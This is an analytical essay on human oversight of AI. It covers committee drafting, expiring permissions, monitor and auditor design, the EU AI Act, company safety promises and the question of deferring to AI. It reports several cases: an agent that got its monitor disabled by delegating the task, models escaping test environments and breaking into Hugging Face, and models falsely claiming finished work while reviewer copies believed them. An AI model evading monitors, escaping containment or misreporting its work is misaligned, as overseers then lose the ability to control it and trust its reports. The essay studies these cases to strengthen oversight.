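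Members can't easily avoid this even if they foresee it. If they reject Draft A, the drafter still has two rounds left, enough to reach Draft B. Security and customer service both prefer C to B, so they do better to accept A. Ali and colleagues prove that the drafter gets her favourite outcome from any starting point if there are enough rounds and every other outcome has an alternative that both she and a majority prefer. The second condition almost always holds in disputes with three or more separate dimensions. The result also holds under several other voting procedures, including some that allow amendments.

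The example suggests a simple safeguard, which is for the committee to finish with one more vote between the whole package and the original rules. Draft C would lose that vote by three to none. Only Draft A could survive it, so the drafter could get no further than that. Committees can also insist on separate votes for separate subjects, since Ali and colleagues show that a drafter gains by bundling them. A fixed last date also helps the drafter. In earlier models that Ali and colleagues discuss, she loses much of her power if people can always reopen the question.

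People keep their authority when they adopt drafts that AI has written, but they keep their influence only if they have real alternatives, can understand them, and can refuse a draft without unacceptable consequences.

### Permissions that expire

Another way to keep people involved is to make decisions lapse unless a person renews them. The case for this is stronger for AI than for most machines, because a company may give an agent a permission in January and be running a different model by June. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds a mathematical reason by showing that no general procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will keep to a fixed goal forever. The proof concerns a very broad class of programs, and engineers may still be able to prove this about a simple one, but for large AI systems it is a reason against permanent approval.

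An agent's permissions should expire, but the limits on it should not. If a committee neglects to renew the agent's permission to use the live payment servers, the agent ends up with less power, whereas if the committee neglects to renew an expiring limit on the agent's payments, the agent ends up with more.

Renewal can become a formality. The American tax cuts of 2001 and 2003 were due to end in 2010. Ali and colleagues recount that Senator Dianne Feinstein had called the end date "critical to my decision to support this legislation", because Congress would be able to look at the cuts again. Congress extended them to 2012 before they expired. Romer and Rosenthal foresaw another problem in 1978, when Congress was considering a bill to review federal programmes from zero every five years. If most members could not bear to lose a programme, the threat of losing it gives the agency that drafts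 its budget more power. The payments company would face the same problem if a lapse cut its agent off entirely. Instead, a lapse could return the agent to a tolerable fallback, such as last year's narrower permissions.

Expiry dates mainly ensure that a person is present, because a permission ends unless someone renews it. They also give that person a regular occasion to use her authority, but if she has never refused a renewal, her influence is doubtful.

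### Exceptions that become routine

Rules can also change without anybody deciding to change them. Hart describes a community with no rules of change, where deviations once dealt with severely are "first tolerated and then pass unnoticed". Organisations that have procedures for changing their rules can drift in the same way. In 1981 NASA's engineers found that hot gas had damaged a rubber seal in one of the space shuttle's boosters, though the design allowed no such damage. The shuttle had come home safely, and over the following flights managers came to treat the damage as a tolerable risk. In January 1986 a seal failed and destroyed Challenger.

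Exceptions for AI systems often have good reasons too. Testing a model's most dangerous capabilities may require switching off some safeguards, but OpenAI has traced one serious incident in 2026 to models running tests under reduced safeguards. At the payments company, the rules might let an engineer on duty suspend a restriction for 24 hours in an emergency. The first time, an engineer suspends it to restore a failed payment system on a Sunday. A year later, engineers suspend it most Fridays because the weekly update runs faster that way. Every suspension is signed, the written rule hasn't changed, and the head of security still has sole authority over it on paper, but in practice the engineers on duty have taken over that authority.

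The company can make this harder by having the software end every exception automatically and count them. If a restriction is suspended three times in three months, it could go back to the committee, which would have to decide whether to keep, change or drop it. Hart thought a system of rules also depends on people who treat the rules as reasons for acting and don't merely predict what will happen if they break them. If the engineers regard the form as a nuisance, counting exceptions will only slow them down.

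### Controls that the agent can't touch

An obvious candidate for an unbreakable rule is that no AI system may change the controls it is under. Written instructions are a poor way to enforce it. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) describes one of the cases OpenAI disclosed in October 2026, in which an agent told never to disable a monitor delegated the task in looser words, and the monitor ended up disabled. The company should therefore enforce the rule through access rights, by keeping the monitor where the agent has no write access.

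The rule also needs careful wording. An agent doesn't change its own controls when it starts a second, unmonitored agent or writes the test its successor must pass, so the rule has to cover copies, helpers and later versions. It also has to address swaps, in which agent A maintains the controls on agent B and B maintains those on A, because neither agent breaks the rule and no person is involved.

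So the ban alone takes authority away from a system without giving it to a person. It also needs a rule of change that names who may alter the controls. At the payments company, an AI system could repair the monitor on the coding agent overnight, but the repair would take effect only when the head of security or her deputy adopted it. She would have authority, and she would also have some influence if she read the repairs or occasionally commissioned a rival fix.

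### Too many decisions, or too little time

Even when the right decisions are reserved for people, there can be too many for them to review properly. Suppose a safety committee meets for six hours a month. It can spend half an hour on each of 12 proposals, but if AI drafters send it 360, it has one minute for each. The committee will then approve whatever looks normal, even if every member is attentive and competent. Romer and Rosenthal expected the same of Congress, where committees overloaded with reviews might become lax about programmes they would never abolish.

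Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, interviewed 18 senior practitioners in fields from banking to defence. In one national ministry, 94% of staff used generative AI every day while the policies for it were still being written. The researchers propose that the authority an organisation gives AI must match its means of overseeing it, because too little oversight creates risk and too much creates pointless friction. This is a hypothesis drawn from the interviews, and they invite others to test it.

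The usual answer is to send people only the important proposals, which gives great power to whoever sorts them, because people never vote on the rest. If an AI system does the sorting, any change it labels "minor" goes through, and a lax rule stays in place if the system never forwards complaints about it. The definition of a minor change should therefore also be reserved for people, and somebody should read a random sample of the changes labeled minor.

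A related question is how often people need to step in during a long task. Li and colleagues work out a simple case. Suppose each step of a task is right with a probability of at least *p*, provided the earlier steps were right. A stretch of *L* steps is then entirely right with a probability of at least *p* to the power *L*. If the designer wants at least an even chance that a stretch contains no fault, and *p* is 0.95, the longest allowable stretch is 13 steps. A task of 100 steps needs eight checks. If each check corrects a faulty stretch with probability *q*, the chance that at least one check lets a fault through is at most

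1 − [*p*^*L* + (1 − *p*^*L*)·*q*]^8.

With *q* at 0.99 the result is 3.8%, Li and colleagues' own illustration. If the person at each check corrects only half of the faulty stretches, the limit rises to 89%. Both figures are upper limits, and a system that repairs some of its own mistakes would do better. But eight weak checks protect much less than eight strong ones, and a company with only a few hours of good human attention should use them where a mistake could not be undone. Li and colleagues recommend a check before any irreversible action for the same reason. They also hold that whoever signs off needs evidence, time and the power to act. A reviewer with one minute per proposal lacks the evidence and the time.

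### Who audits the auditor?

An auditor can lack independence because the developer chose her, pays her and could replace her next year, or because she uses the developer's models to read the evidence. Either can make her miss things, even if she is honest.

There is good evidence that auditors' financial dependence on the companies they audit matters. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories normally hired their own pollution auditors. In an experiment that economists ran with the environmental regulator, the regulator assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were much less likely to pass a factory that broke the pollution limit, and the factories went on to pollute less. An AI regulator or an insurer could assign auditors in the same way. Auditors' dependence on the AI they audit is a newer problem. An audit firm that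 checks an agent with the agent's own model, or with one trained on much the same text, may miss the same problems the agent does, so the rules should cover the auditor's tools as well as the auditor's contract.

An auditor's independence gives her influence because it gives other people reason to believe her. She has authority only if a negative report stops something, for instance by blocking a release until the board has answered the report in writing.

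Somebody then has to check the auditors. According to *Who's in charge here?* (Simon, 2026), Jeff Dunn of the Digital Trust Council told a Harvard panel that an evaluation nobody validates or audits is "just a marketing stunt". But whoever validates the evaluation could also be wrong, and so could whoever checks the validator. The payments company might have one AI system audit the agent, a second system audit the first, and a third audit the second.

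Li and colleagues show why a longer chain of monitors may add nothing. Suppose two runs of an agent leave exactly the same record, but in one of them the agent has drifted from its goal. A monitor that reads only the record must give the same verdict on both, so it gets one wrong, and so does every further monitor that reads the same record. They give the example of an invented reference in a scientific paper, which can look real to someone who reads only the paper, though a search of the literature would show that it doesn't exist. They also mention a report by the consultancy Deloitte, published by the Australian government, that contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. It came to light only after a university researcher alerted the media.

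The regress ends sooner if auditors look at something the agent didn't write. An auditor at the payments company should compare the agent's log with the bank's statements and the customers' complaints, and one such comparison may be more useful than reading the log three more times. Li and colleagues conclude that human judgement is an "ineliminable" requirement. Their proof supports only the weaker claim that the missing information must come from outside the record, and a bank statement can supply it with no person involved. Their case for people depends on their stated assumption that the system is meant to serve human purposes, so its goal must trace back to people who may revise it.

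People also have to answer for the result. When Air Canada's chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about a discount, the airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, and a tribunal rejected that argument. If somebody can be held responsible, the auditors don't need a supreme auditor above them. The audit firm checks the company, a regulator rechecks a sample of the firm's audits, and customers and journalists can report what both have missed. Avijit Ghosh of the AI platform Hugging Face said on the same Harvard panel that if society let only 20 approved organisations evaluate models, it would probably lose insights that members of the public could provide by filing bug reports.

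Each of these parties can be wrong, but they know different things, so one may catch a false pass that the others miss. This protection weakens if the audit firm, the regulator and the journalists all use the same AI model to read the evidence, because the model's mistakes could then mislead all of them.

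## What do laws and company rules now require of people?

The payments company can reserve decisions for its staff, but it can drop that rule whenever it becomes inconvenient. Laws and public promises are harder to drop. As of the start of December 2026, however, the EU's main duties on human oversight do not take effect for another year, most of the AI companies' promises are voluntary, and several stricter limits are only proposals. The table covers the rules and promises that already exist.

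| Requirement | Status | What a person must do | Who checks | If a company fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules for high-risk AI | Law, with duties from December 2027 | Understand, override and stop the system | Usually the system's maker, then national authorities | Fines |
| US rules for securities firms | In force | Answer for automated systems as a named supervisor | Financial regulators | Fines, sometimes suspension |
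| Singapore's framework for AI agents | Published guidance | Approve critical or irreversible steps | The company itself | No penalty |
| White House Accord | Voluntary promise | Oversee the controls from a seat on the board | An outside auditor | No penalty |
| OpenAI's safety reviews | Company policy | Review a model before each new stage | An internal advisory group and a board committee | Mostly up to the company |

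### Overseers under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has the most detailed rule about overseers. It applies to high-risk AI systems, such as software that sorts job applicants or decides who gets a loan. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the maker of such a system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it runs. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice anomalies, interpret and override its output, and stop it safely. The design must also help them stay aware of their tendency to trust the system too much. The compliance guide *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)* explains that a separate article requires the company using the system to appoint overseers with competence, training and authority.

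Article 14 requires that people be able to override a system, but it rarely requires them to approve what the system does. The recruiter whose software sorts applicants into green, amber and red would need a way to overrule a red rating, but Article 14 would let the software send the rejections without waiting for her, though data protection law might not. The article requires approval only for remote biometric identification, such as software that matches faces in a crowd against a watch list. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can lift this requirement for police and border authorities, who are among the most likely users.

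None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that summer moved them to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the delay to technical standards and national authorities not being ready. It also weakens a duty that already applied. Companies had to ensure that staff who work with AI knew enough about it, and now they only have to take measures to support that knowledge.

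Even in 2028, Article 14 will probably not cover the payments company's coding agent, because writing software is not one of the high-risk uses. The Act classifies systems by what people use them for, so a simple program that ranks job applicants counts as high-risk, while a very capable agent that rewrites a company's monitors may not.

Critics doubt the rule will achieve much where it does apply. McClune (2026), in *AI’s human in the loop means you*, complains that nobody specifies who the overseer is or how anyone will enforce the duty. She describes companies that laid off senior staff to pay for AI and then hired them back as contractors to supervise it. She also cites a report that several contractors OpenAI relied on to grade its models' answers lost their jobs for letting AI do it.

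McClune overstates the first complaint, since the company has to name somebody with the right training and powers. A more serious gap is that the article lists what overseers must be able to do but doesn't require anyone to show that they do it. An engineer could have every ability on the list and still catch only 8% of dangerous commands, a rate that the tests of Claude Code suggest for some engineers.

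The EU AI Act's article on human oversight describes it as a way to deal with risks that remain after the Act's other requirements, such as those on accuracy and testing, have been applied. Lawmakers did not mean it to be the only safeguard. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes a researcher who complains that too many people treat it as a panacea. National authorities could discourage this by asking companies for the results of tests that plant errors for the overseer to catch, along with the overseer's job description.

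### What EU officials can do to AI developers

EU law applies more directly to the companies that build the most capable models. Makers of general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and coding agents, have had duties since August 2025, and under the original timetable in *Article 113* the Commission could fine them from August 2026. Makers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. The Commission can now evaluate a model and restrict its sale in the EU. Its fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported in August.

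The summer's amending law gave the AI Office, the Commission's department for AI, more powers over systems that a developer builds on its own model, such as a company's own chatbot. Its officials may enter a developer's premises in the EU, copy records and question staff. The office may also order access to the system, appoint independent auditors, and make a developer's promises legally binding. A developer that refuses an inspection risks a daily penalty of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover until it complies. For a company with a yearly turnover of €36.5 billion, the maximum is €5 million a day.

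These powers help officials find out what a developer has done, but they don't require a person to make any of the company's decisions. A developer could let an AI system approve a release, as long as the developer met its other duties and somebody could answer the officials' questions.

The strongest criticism of the Act is that it exempts research, testing and development done before a system or model goes on the market. The most alarming incidents of 2026, in which models at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta reached outside systems, happened during testing. A university lab with an experimental model could not cope with the duties of a large company, which is a reason to exempt small labs but does little to justify exempting a test that runs thousands of agents with hacking skills.

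### Named supervisors and set checkpoints

Financial regulators have long held people responsible for what machines do. In the United States, broker-dealers, which trade securities for customers and for themselves, must supervise the automated systems they use and name the individuals responsible. An article in the National Law Review explains that a firm can't avoid liability for a malfunctioning trading program by blaming the software.

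Such rules did not prevent large losses at Knight Capital, an American trading firm. In August 2012 a faulty software update flooded the stock market with unwanted orders, and the firm lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes. Before trading opened, its systems had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but nobody acted on them. The firm had responsible people, but they didn't stop the losses because they had not arranged to read the warnings. The regulator later fined the firm $12 million. It could identify which procedures had been missing, and other firms could then fix theirs.

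The National Law Review article proposes copying the approach for AI. A company would assign a senior person to answer for each highly autonomous system, and she would need the power to pause it and enough understanding to know when. Written procedures would set out how the company monitors the system and when it calls in a person. The duties would grow with the system's independence, so a program allowed to modify its own code would need far more supervision than one that drafts emails. The company would also have to document a person's approval before a model could modify itself or build its successor.

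The named supervisor risks becoming a scapegoat, blamed for a system that nobody could have supervised. The power to pause the system partly protects her, because she can refuse to run what she doesn't understand, but only if the company can withstand the pause.

Singapore published a framework for AI agents in January 2026. According to an opinion piece on the Norwegian technology site Digi.no, it asks people to approve only critical and irreversible steps. Between approvals, the agent works within technical limits on what it can access, and other AI agents monitor it and raise an alarm if it behaves oddly. The framework is guidance, so companies are not legally required to follow it.

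Having people approve only the critical steps uses their attention better than having them approve every command, but it depends on somebody recognising those steps in advance, which is hard. Moving money out of an account is obviously critical, but uploading code to the wrong repository looks routine and is just as irreversible. The payments company could start with a short list of checkpoints and add one whenever an incident or near miss reveals a step it had overlooked. Digi.no recommends that Norway require companies to document that their control works, not just that a person is present. Singapore's approach would be stronger with the same requirement.

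### What the AI companies have promised

On 29 September 2026 the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the accord asks companies to set up four layers: controls on their models, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent outside auditor, and an independent board committee that receives reports from the other three and makes sure problems get fixed.

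The accord gives people a place at the top, since a board committee consists of people, but it doesn't specify how much of the work below them people must do. It also doesn't establish a common auditor appointed by the government or a single method of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so each company can choose its own. Trump called the accord morally binding, and it has no penalties. Its defenders can fairly reply that it got six competitors to accept the same outline within weeks, which legislation rarely does, and that the text allows the measures to be made law later.

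OpenAI has published the most detail about its own procedures. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, use by employees, and public release, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. During research, when the company is least sure how a model will behave, it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, and it trains its most capable models without live internet access. As a model gains access to more systems, the company relies more on alignment and on controls built into the product.

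On paper, people hold the final authority. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group makes recommendations, the company's leaders decide on them, and a committee of the board oversees those decisions. The November document is vaguer about when this happens. It provides only that the advisory group and the committee "may" look at the decision to let a model advance.

The company also requires a safety case for research jobs in which models act as agents. These safety cases may be less rigorous than those used in nuclear power or aviation. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI, because each new level of ability brings behaviour nobody has seen before. Structured documents that don't meet that standard are still useful,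 because someone has to write down why a training run is safe.

The order that halts a job's output within 35 seconds goes through a system called Control Room, which Raj (2026) describes in *Stopped in 35 secs*. Each research job gets an identification number when it starts and must send that number with every request for output from a model. The software that runs the model then checks with Control Room whether the job may continue, and refuses the request if someone has ordered a stop. A stop can take up to 35 seconds because the software briefly stores recent answers instead of checking again for every request. If Control Room breaks down, every job loses access.

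CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* reports that either a person or a monitoring system can order a stop, and that the job's own program may keep running without the model. It adds that OpenAI has released no independent test results, and no figures on how often it has used the kill switch or how many stops were false alarms.

The 35 seconds needed to halt a job start only once a person or system has decided to stop it. In September a model in training found a way onto the internet. OpenAI's monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. That person then had to work out what had happened, and the company allows staff 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. Noticing a problem and deciding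 to stop the job can therefore take many times longer than the halt.

That may be fast enough for some failures. OpenAI ran the records of the July incident, in which its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, through its new monitors. The monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped from their test environment and more than 30 hours before they got into Hugging Face's systems. This is encouraging but not strong evidence, because OpenAI built the monitors after it knew what the agents had done, and a new kind of escape would be a better test.

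OpenAI's promises have some legal backing. Its safety committee, a four-person panel led by the computer scientist Zico Kolter, can halt the release of a system it considers unsafe. In 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware made his oversight part of their agreements with the company. The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?* reports that Sam Altman, the chief executive, left the panel in 2024, which seemed to make it more independent. Kolter would not disclose whether the panel had ever stopped or delayed a release, so outsiders can't tell how much influence it has in practice. California has since sued OpenAI, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

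The main criticism of such promises is that a company can rewrite them. When OpenAI updated its framework in 2025, it reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as AiNews' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* reported. This makes the promise weakest when competition is strongest. However, OpenAI has kept to some costly decisions. It withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, and its monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the cost of the computing it covers, according to Help Net Security.

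Anthropic took a different position in August, when it cited a 186-page risk report to argue that it did not need to pause its most capable models as long as its safeguards held, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. It has since delayed the first phase of training for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'* reports. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework called for a review of the safety case before public release once a model reached certain dangerous abilities, and extended this to large internal uses of models that could speed up AI research. All three companies therefore promise some review before a model gains wider use, but each writes its own standard and applies it to itself.

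### Who gets to look inside

Outside auditors could correct this if they have enough access. In September, Altman pledged to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, as Anthropic had already promised. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. The terms vary widely, as thezvi describes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | What it examines | Limits |
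|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developer | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | That run only, at first |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on internal models |
| Goodfire | What goes on inside models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

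The agreements have strengths. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential details from its reports, but not because a finding is unfavourable. If Apollo learns something in conversation that it can't establish independently, it needs OpenAI's formal confirmation to publish it, but it may report a refusal to confirm. METR can set its own priorities within the run it examines.

But OpenAI limits what the assessors can learn, and so what they can report. It chooses which employees Apollo may talk to, and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) says that in many cases it also approves the members of the assessors' teams. If an employee outside the approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo must bring OpenAI in before a substantive conversation. None of the four assessors has access to the company's internal messages, an omission that Sydney Von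 Arx of the research group Nightingale criticises in HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. None will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which thezvi considers the main job of an embedded evaluator.

OpenAI replies that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. Six-week and four-month pilots are a reasonable start, but they fall well short of Altman's pledge, and an assessor who finds a serious problem has no power to stop a training run.

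Auditors with more access would also need enough time to use it. METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit had six days on site to investigate the Hugging Face incident. There was so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they rated as much worse than that of human researchers. One of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. None of the rules described here specifies how much of the evidence an outside auditor must read personally.

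Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create a common standards body by early 2027, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, according to thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. Each company now sets its own terms for each assessor, and a shared body could end that. The body's independence would depend on who pays for it and who can dismiss its staff. If its three largest members financed and directed it, it would have a conflict of interest.

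In *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI*, August (2026) wants governments to make outside checking compulsory. August, an AI auditor, describes a university chatbot that was supposed to answer questions about the academic calendar but had begun to open students' personal records. The engineers fixed it but kept no official record, because no rule required one. She proposes that developers register their most capable models before release, report incidents within a legal deadline, and give auditors access to their testing environments as well as their finished products. None of this would require anyone to slow down, which makes it easier for competing countries to adopt. It would also bring work to auditors like her, but the university's case still supports her point about records, since it came to light only because the university had hired her.

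### Proposed limits on the systems themselves

All these rules leave AI free to become more capable and ask people to keep up. Some proposals would limit the systems instead.

In September 2026 US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill, which has not become law, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. In November Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. Reason magazine, which reported this, argues that the broader bill would make today's AI illegal.

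A ban would keep people building AI without relying on reviewers to catch anything, which is an advantage over human review. But it is hard to decide where to draw the line. Casar's narrower version avoids outlawing whole classes of existing products, but by Anthropic's own measure, Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August, with a person supervising. Lawmakers would have to decide whether a company breaks the law at 50%, at 90%, or only when nobody supervises. Requiring a documented human approval before a model builds its successor would be easier to enforce, but people could also more easily give that approval without thought.

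OpenAI says that fully autonomous self-improvement is not happening today and that nobody should pursue it until it is safe. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* reports that the company would make any decision to pursue it depend on human control and informed democratic choices. OpenAI has not proposed a procedure for voters to make that choice.

On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further and proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says the limits would rise as safety methods and human abilities improved, and developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each one. Such limits address the problem of checking AI's work more directly than any rule about overseers, because people can judge work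 more easily when its author's ability is not far beyond their own.

A limit needs a measure, and Altman and Brockman suggest perplexity, used alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If a text has *N* words and the model gave the words that actually came next the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, with *n* = *N*, its perplexity is

(*p*₁ · *p*₂ · … · *p*ₙ)^(−1/*N*).

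Suppose a model gave four successive words the probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/8. Their product is 1/128, so the perplexity is the fourth root of 128, or about 3.4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 3.4 equally likely words each time. More capable models usually have lower perplexity, so a limit on capability would set a minimum perplexity.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work together, but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to manipulate, and would push developers towards more reinforcement learning. The last objection is the most worrying, because reinforcement learning, which trains by trial and error, can teach a model to carry out long tasks on a computer without making it much better at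 predicting text. Two models could then have the same perplexity even if only one could run a company's servers for a day. A developer near the floor could also easily manipulate the measure by training its model to predict the test text badly.

Altman and Brockman have a partial answer, because they don't propose to use perplexity alone and want the conditions for passing the first limit to focus on how well people can monitor a model. A model that hides its reasoning could fail those conditions whatever its perplexity. They leave open who would set the limits, who would check them, and what would happen to a developer that exceeded one. They also grant that applying shared standards will require some judgement, so who does the judging would matter as much as the measure used.

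Governments have given few specifics. After meeting President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but he gave no details. According to the Chinese account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement.

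Without a written text, "involved" could describe an officer who approves each strike, or one who approved a mission hours earlier and has not looked at it since. Officials can still point to a spoken agreement when they negotiate something more exact. An earlier commitment was clearer: in November 2024 the White House wrote that Presidents Biden and Xi had affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. That statement identifies the decision people must keep, though neither country can inspect the other's command systems to see whether they do.

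## Should people hand the work over once AI does it better?

If AI would decide better, keeping decisions with people leads to more mistakes. Suppose the payments company's human auditors approve four unsafe releases in every hundred, and an AI auditor would approve one. Keeping the human auditors then lets through three more unsafe releases in every hundred, and customers bear much of the harm. Some safety researchers think people will have to hand over work like this because people are too slow to keep up. Others think people should keep the final say however good AI becomes. Still others would slow AI development so that nobody has to choose in a hurry.

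People can hand over the labour without deferring to AI systems, which would mean letting them decide safety questions without people checking the substance. Carlsmith points out in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* that AI systems could do research better than the best human experts while people still evaluated the work as it appeared and stepped in when they found a problem. If a company's AI auditor writes every report and the head of security retests one release in ten, the company has automated its auditing without deferring. It starts to defer if she stops retesting, or if her retests could no longer reveal a fault.

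### Too slow to keep up

In 2023 a team at OpenAI called Superalignment set out to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" because people would be unable to supervise AI systems much smarter than themselves, according to Transformer. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, gave a practical reason as well in episode 24 of the podcast AXRP (2023). He said that recruiting AI is like recruiting more researchers, except that a company can add AI researchers by buying more chips. The team later collapsed, and Leike now leads alignment science at Anthropic.

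There are still few human researchers. According to Transformer, about 100 people worked full time on catastrophic risks from AI when OpenAI introduced its first GPT model, and about six times as many did by 2025. If AI labour doubles every five months, as EleutherAI's model assumes, it grows 28-fold in two years.

Carlsmith argues that people don't need to solve the whole problem themselves. If they could work out how to build a safe superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, they could also build a system about as good as they are at safety research, which should be no harder. That system could then help with the rest. So people could succeed with that system's help whenever they could succeed alone, and possibly when they couldn't. This is a good argument for trying, but it doesn't show that a company in a hurry could tell whether it had built such a system.

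Leike made a similar case in January 2026, in *Alignment is not solved*. He wants a model that does this research as well as people and "that we trust more than ourselves" to do it. He expects to get there by gradually improving present systems, whose work people can still read. But he concedes that his team made little progress in 2025 on tasks where human judgement is unreliable, and that current methods won't work the same way once people can't follow what the models do.

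*How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, predicts that companies will find it increasingly hard to compete without deferring to AIs. It calls a rushed handover hugely risky and strongly prefers buying time. So although the growth of AI labour makes it hard to avoid using AI in safety research, whether people must also stop checking that research depends on how fast developers choose to go.

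### What would have to be true first

Defenders of handover usually set two conditions. The AI system must be more capable than the people it replaces at everything the work requires, including thinking of what might go wrong. It must also be more trustworthy, meaning it will stay as safe on the job as it appeared in tests. It doesn't have to be perfect, because people leak secrets, get tired and make mistakes too.

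Capability is the easier condition to test. A developer could remove a year of safety research from a model's training data, have the model work on the same problems, and compare its results with what people found. Trust is harder to test because a system might behave well only when it can tell that somebody is testing it.

An AI auditor that misses fewer faults on average can still make it more likely that every company misses the same one. Suppose 50 companies each have their own auditor, and each auditor independently misses a certain fault 4% of the time. On average, two companies will miss it, and it is almost impossible that all 50 will. If all 50 use the same AI auditor, which misses such faults 2% of the time but makes the same mistake everywhere, the average falls to one company, but there is a 2% chance that all 50 miss the fault. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether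 society can cope with all 50 failures at once.

Redwood Research adds other conditions. The system must not be scheming, which means covertly pursuing its own aims. It must do good work on questions whose answers nobody can check, such as which risks to tackle first. It should be only slightly more capable than the work requires, because a weaker system is easier to oversee and less likely to scheme. It must also remain corrigible, meaning that a designated group of people can still correct it. People would keep long-run decisions about values, such as how to govern the Earth.

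The initial system wouldn't need to be perfectly trustworthy if it were good enough to make its successors more trustworthy than itself. Redwood Research calls this range of starting points the "Basin of Good Deference". An invented example shows how it might work. Say an AI system makes a mistake in a share *f* of its safety decisions, and also misses a share *f* of mistakes when it checks them. A mistake then gets through with probability *f* × *f*. Say too that each generation faces harder problems, which multiply the result by 2.5. The next system's share of mistakes is

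2.5 · *f*².

A system that starts at 30% has successors at 22.5%, 12.7% and 4%. One that starts at 50% has successors at 62.5% and then 98%. The boundary is 40%, and a small difference in the first system around that point determines whether all the later ones rise or fall.

The example assumes that a system's checks are independent of its mistakes. If the misunderstanding behind each mistake also makes the system miss it when checking, the formula becomes 2.5 · *f*. Then even a system that starts at 2% gets worse with each generation, and there is no basin.

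There is some evidence that AI reviewers share such misunderstandings. In April 2026 Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* described working with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on long, difficult tasks. The models often skipped the hardest parts, claimed to have finished, and admitted that they hadn't when asked directly. Separate copies that reviewed the work sometimes believed these false write-ups, occasionally even when their instructions described the exact kind of cheating to look for. This is one researcher's experience with unusually hard tasks, and developers have since released stronger models. He gave a 70% chance that the problem would shrink greatly within a year, but thought it very likely to persist on work where human experts disagree.

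Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) also argues that AI systems are not aligned well enough to take over alignment research. Its author thinks AI can help with the long series of experiments that people still need to run. But he finds it encouraging that alignment has kept improving even though people can no longer reliably supervise everything AI does. He attributes the improvement to the models not colluding much, which lets developers use some models to monitor others.

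A Redwood Research author is fairly confident that something like such a basin exists, though he thinks it unclear how it would work. If the first handover goes well, he puts the chance that the AI systems manage the remaining risks at perhaps over 90%, even with only a month's lead over rivals. He presents this figure as his current view and gives no calculation for it. The estimate also excludes the chance that the first handover goes badly, which accounts for most of the danger.

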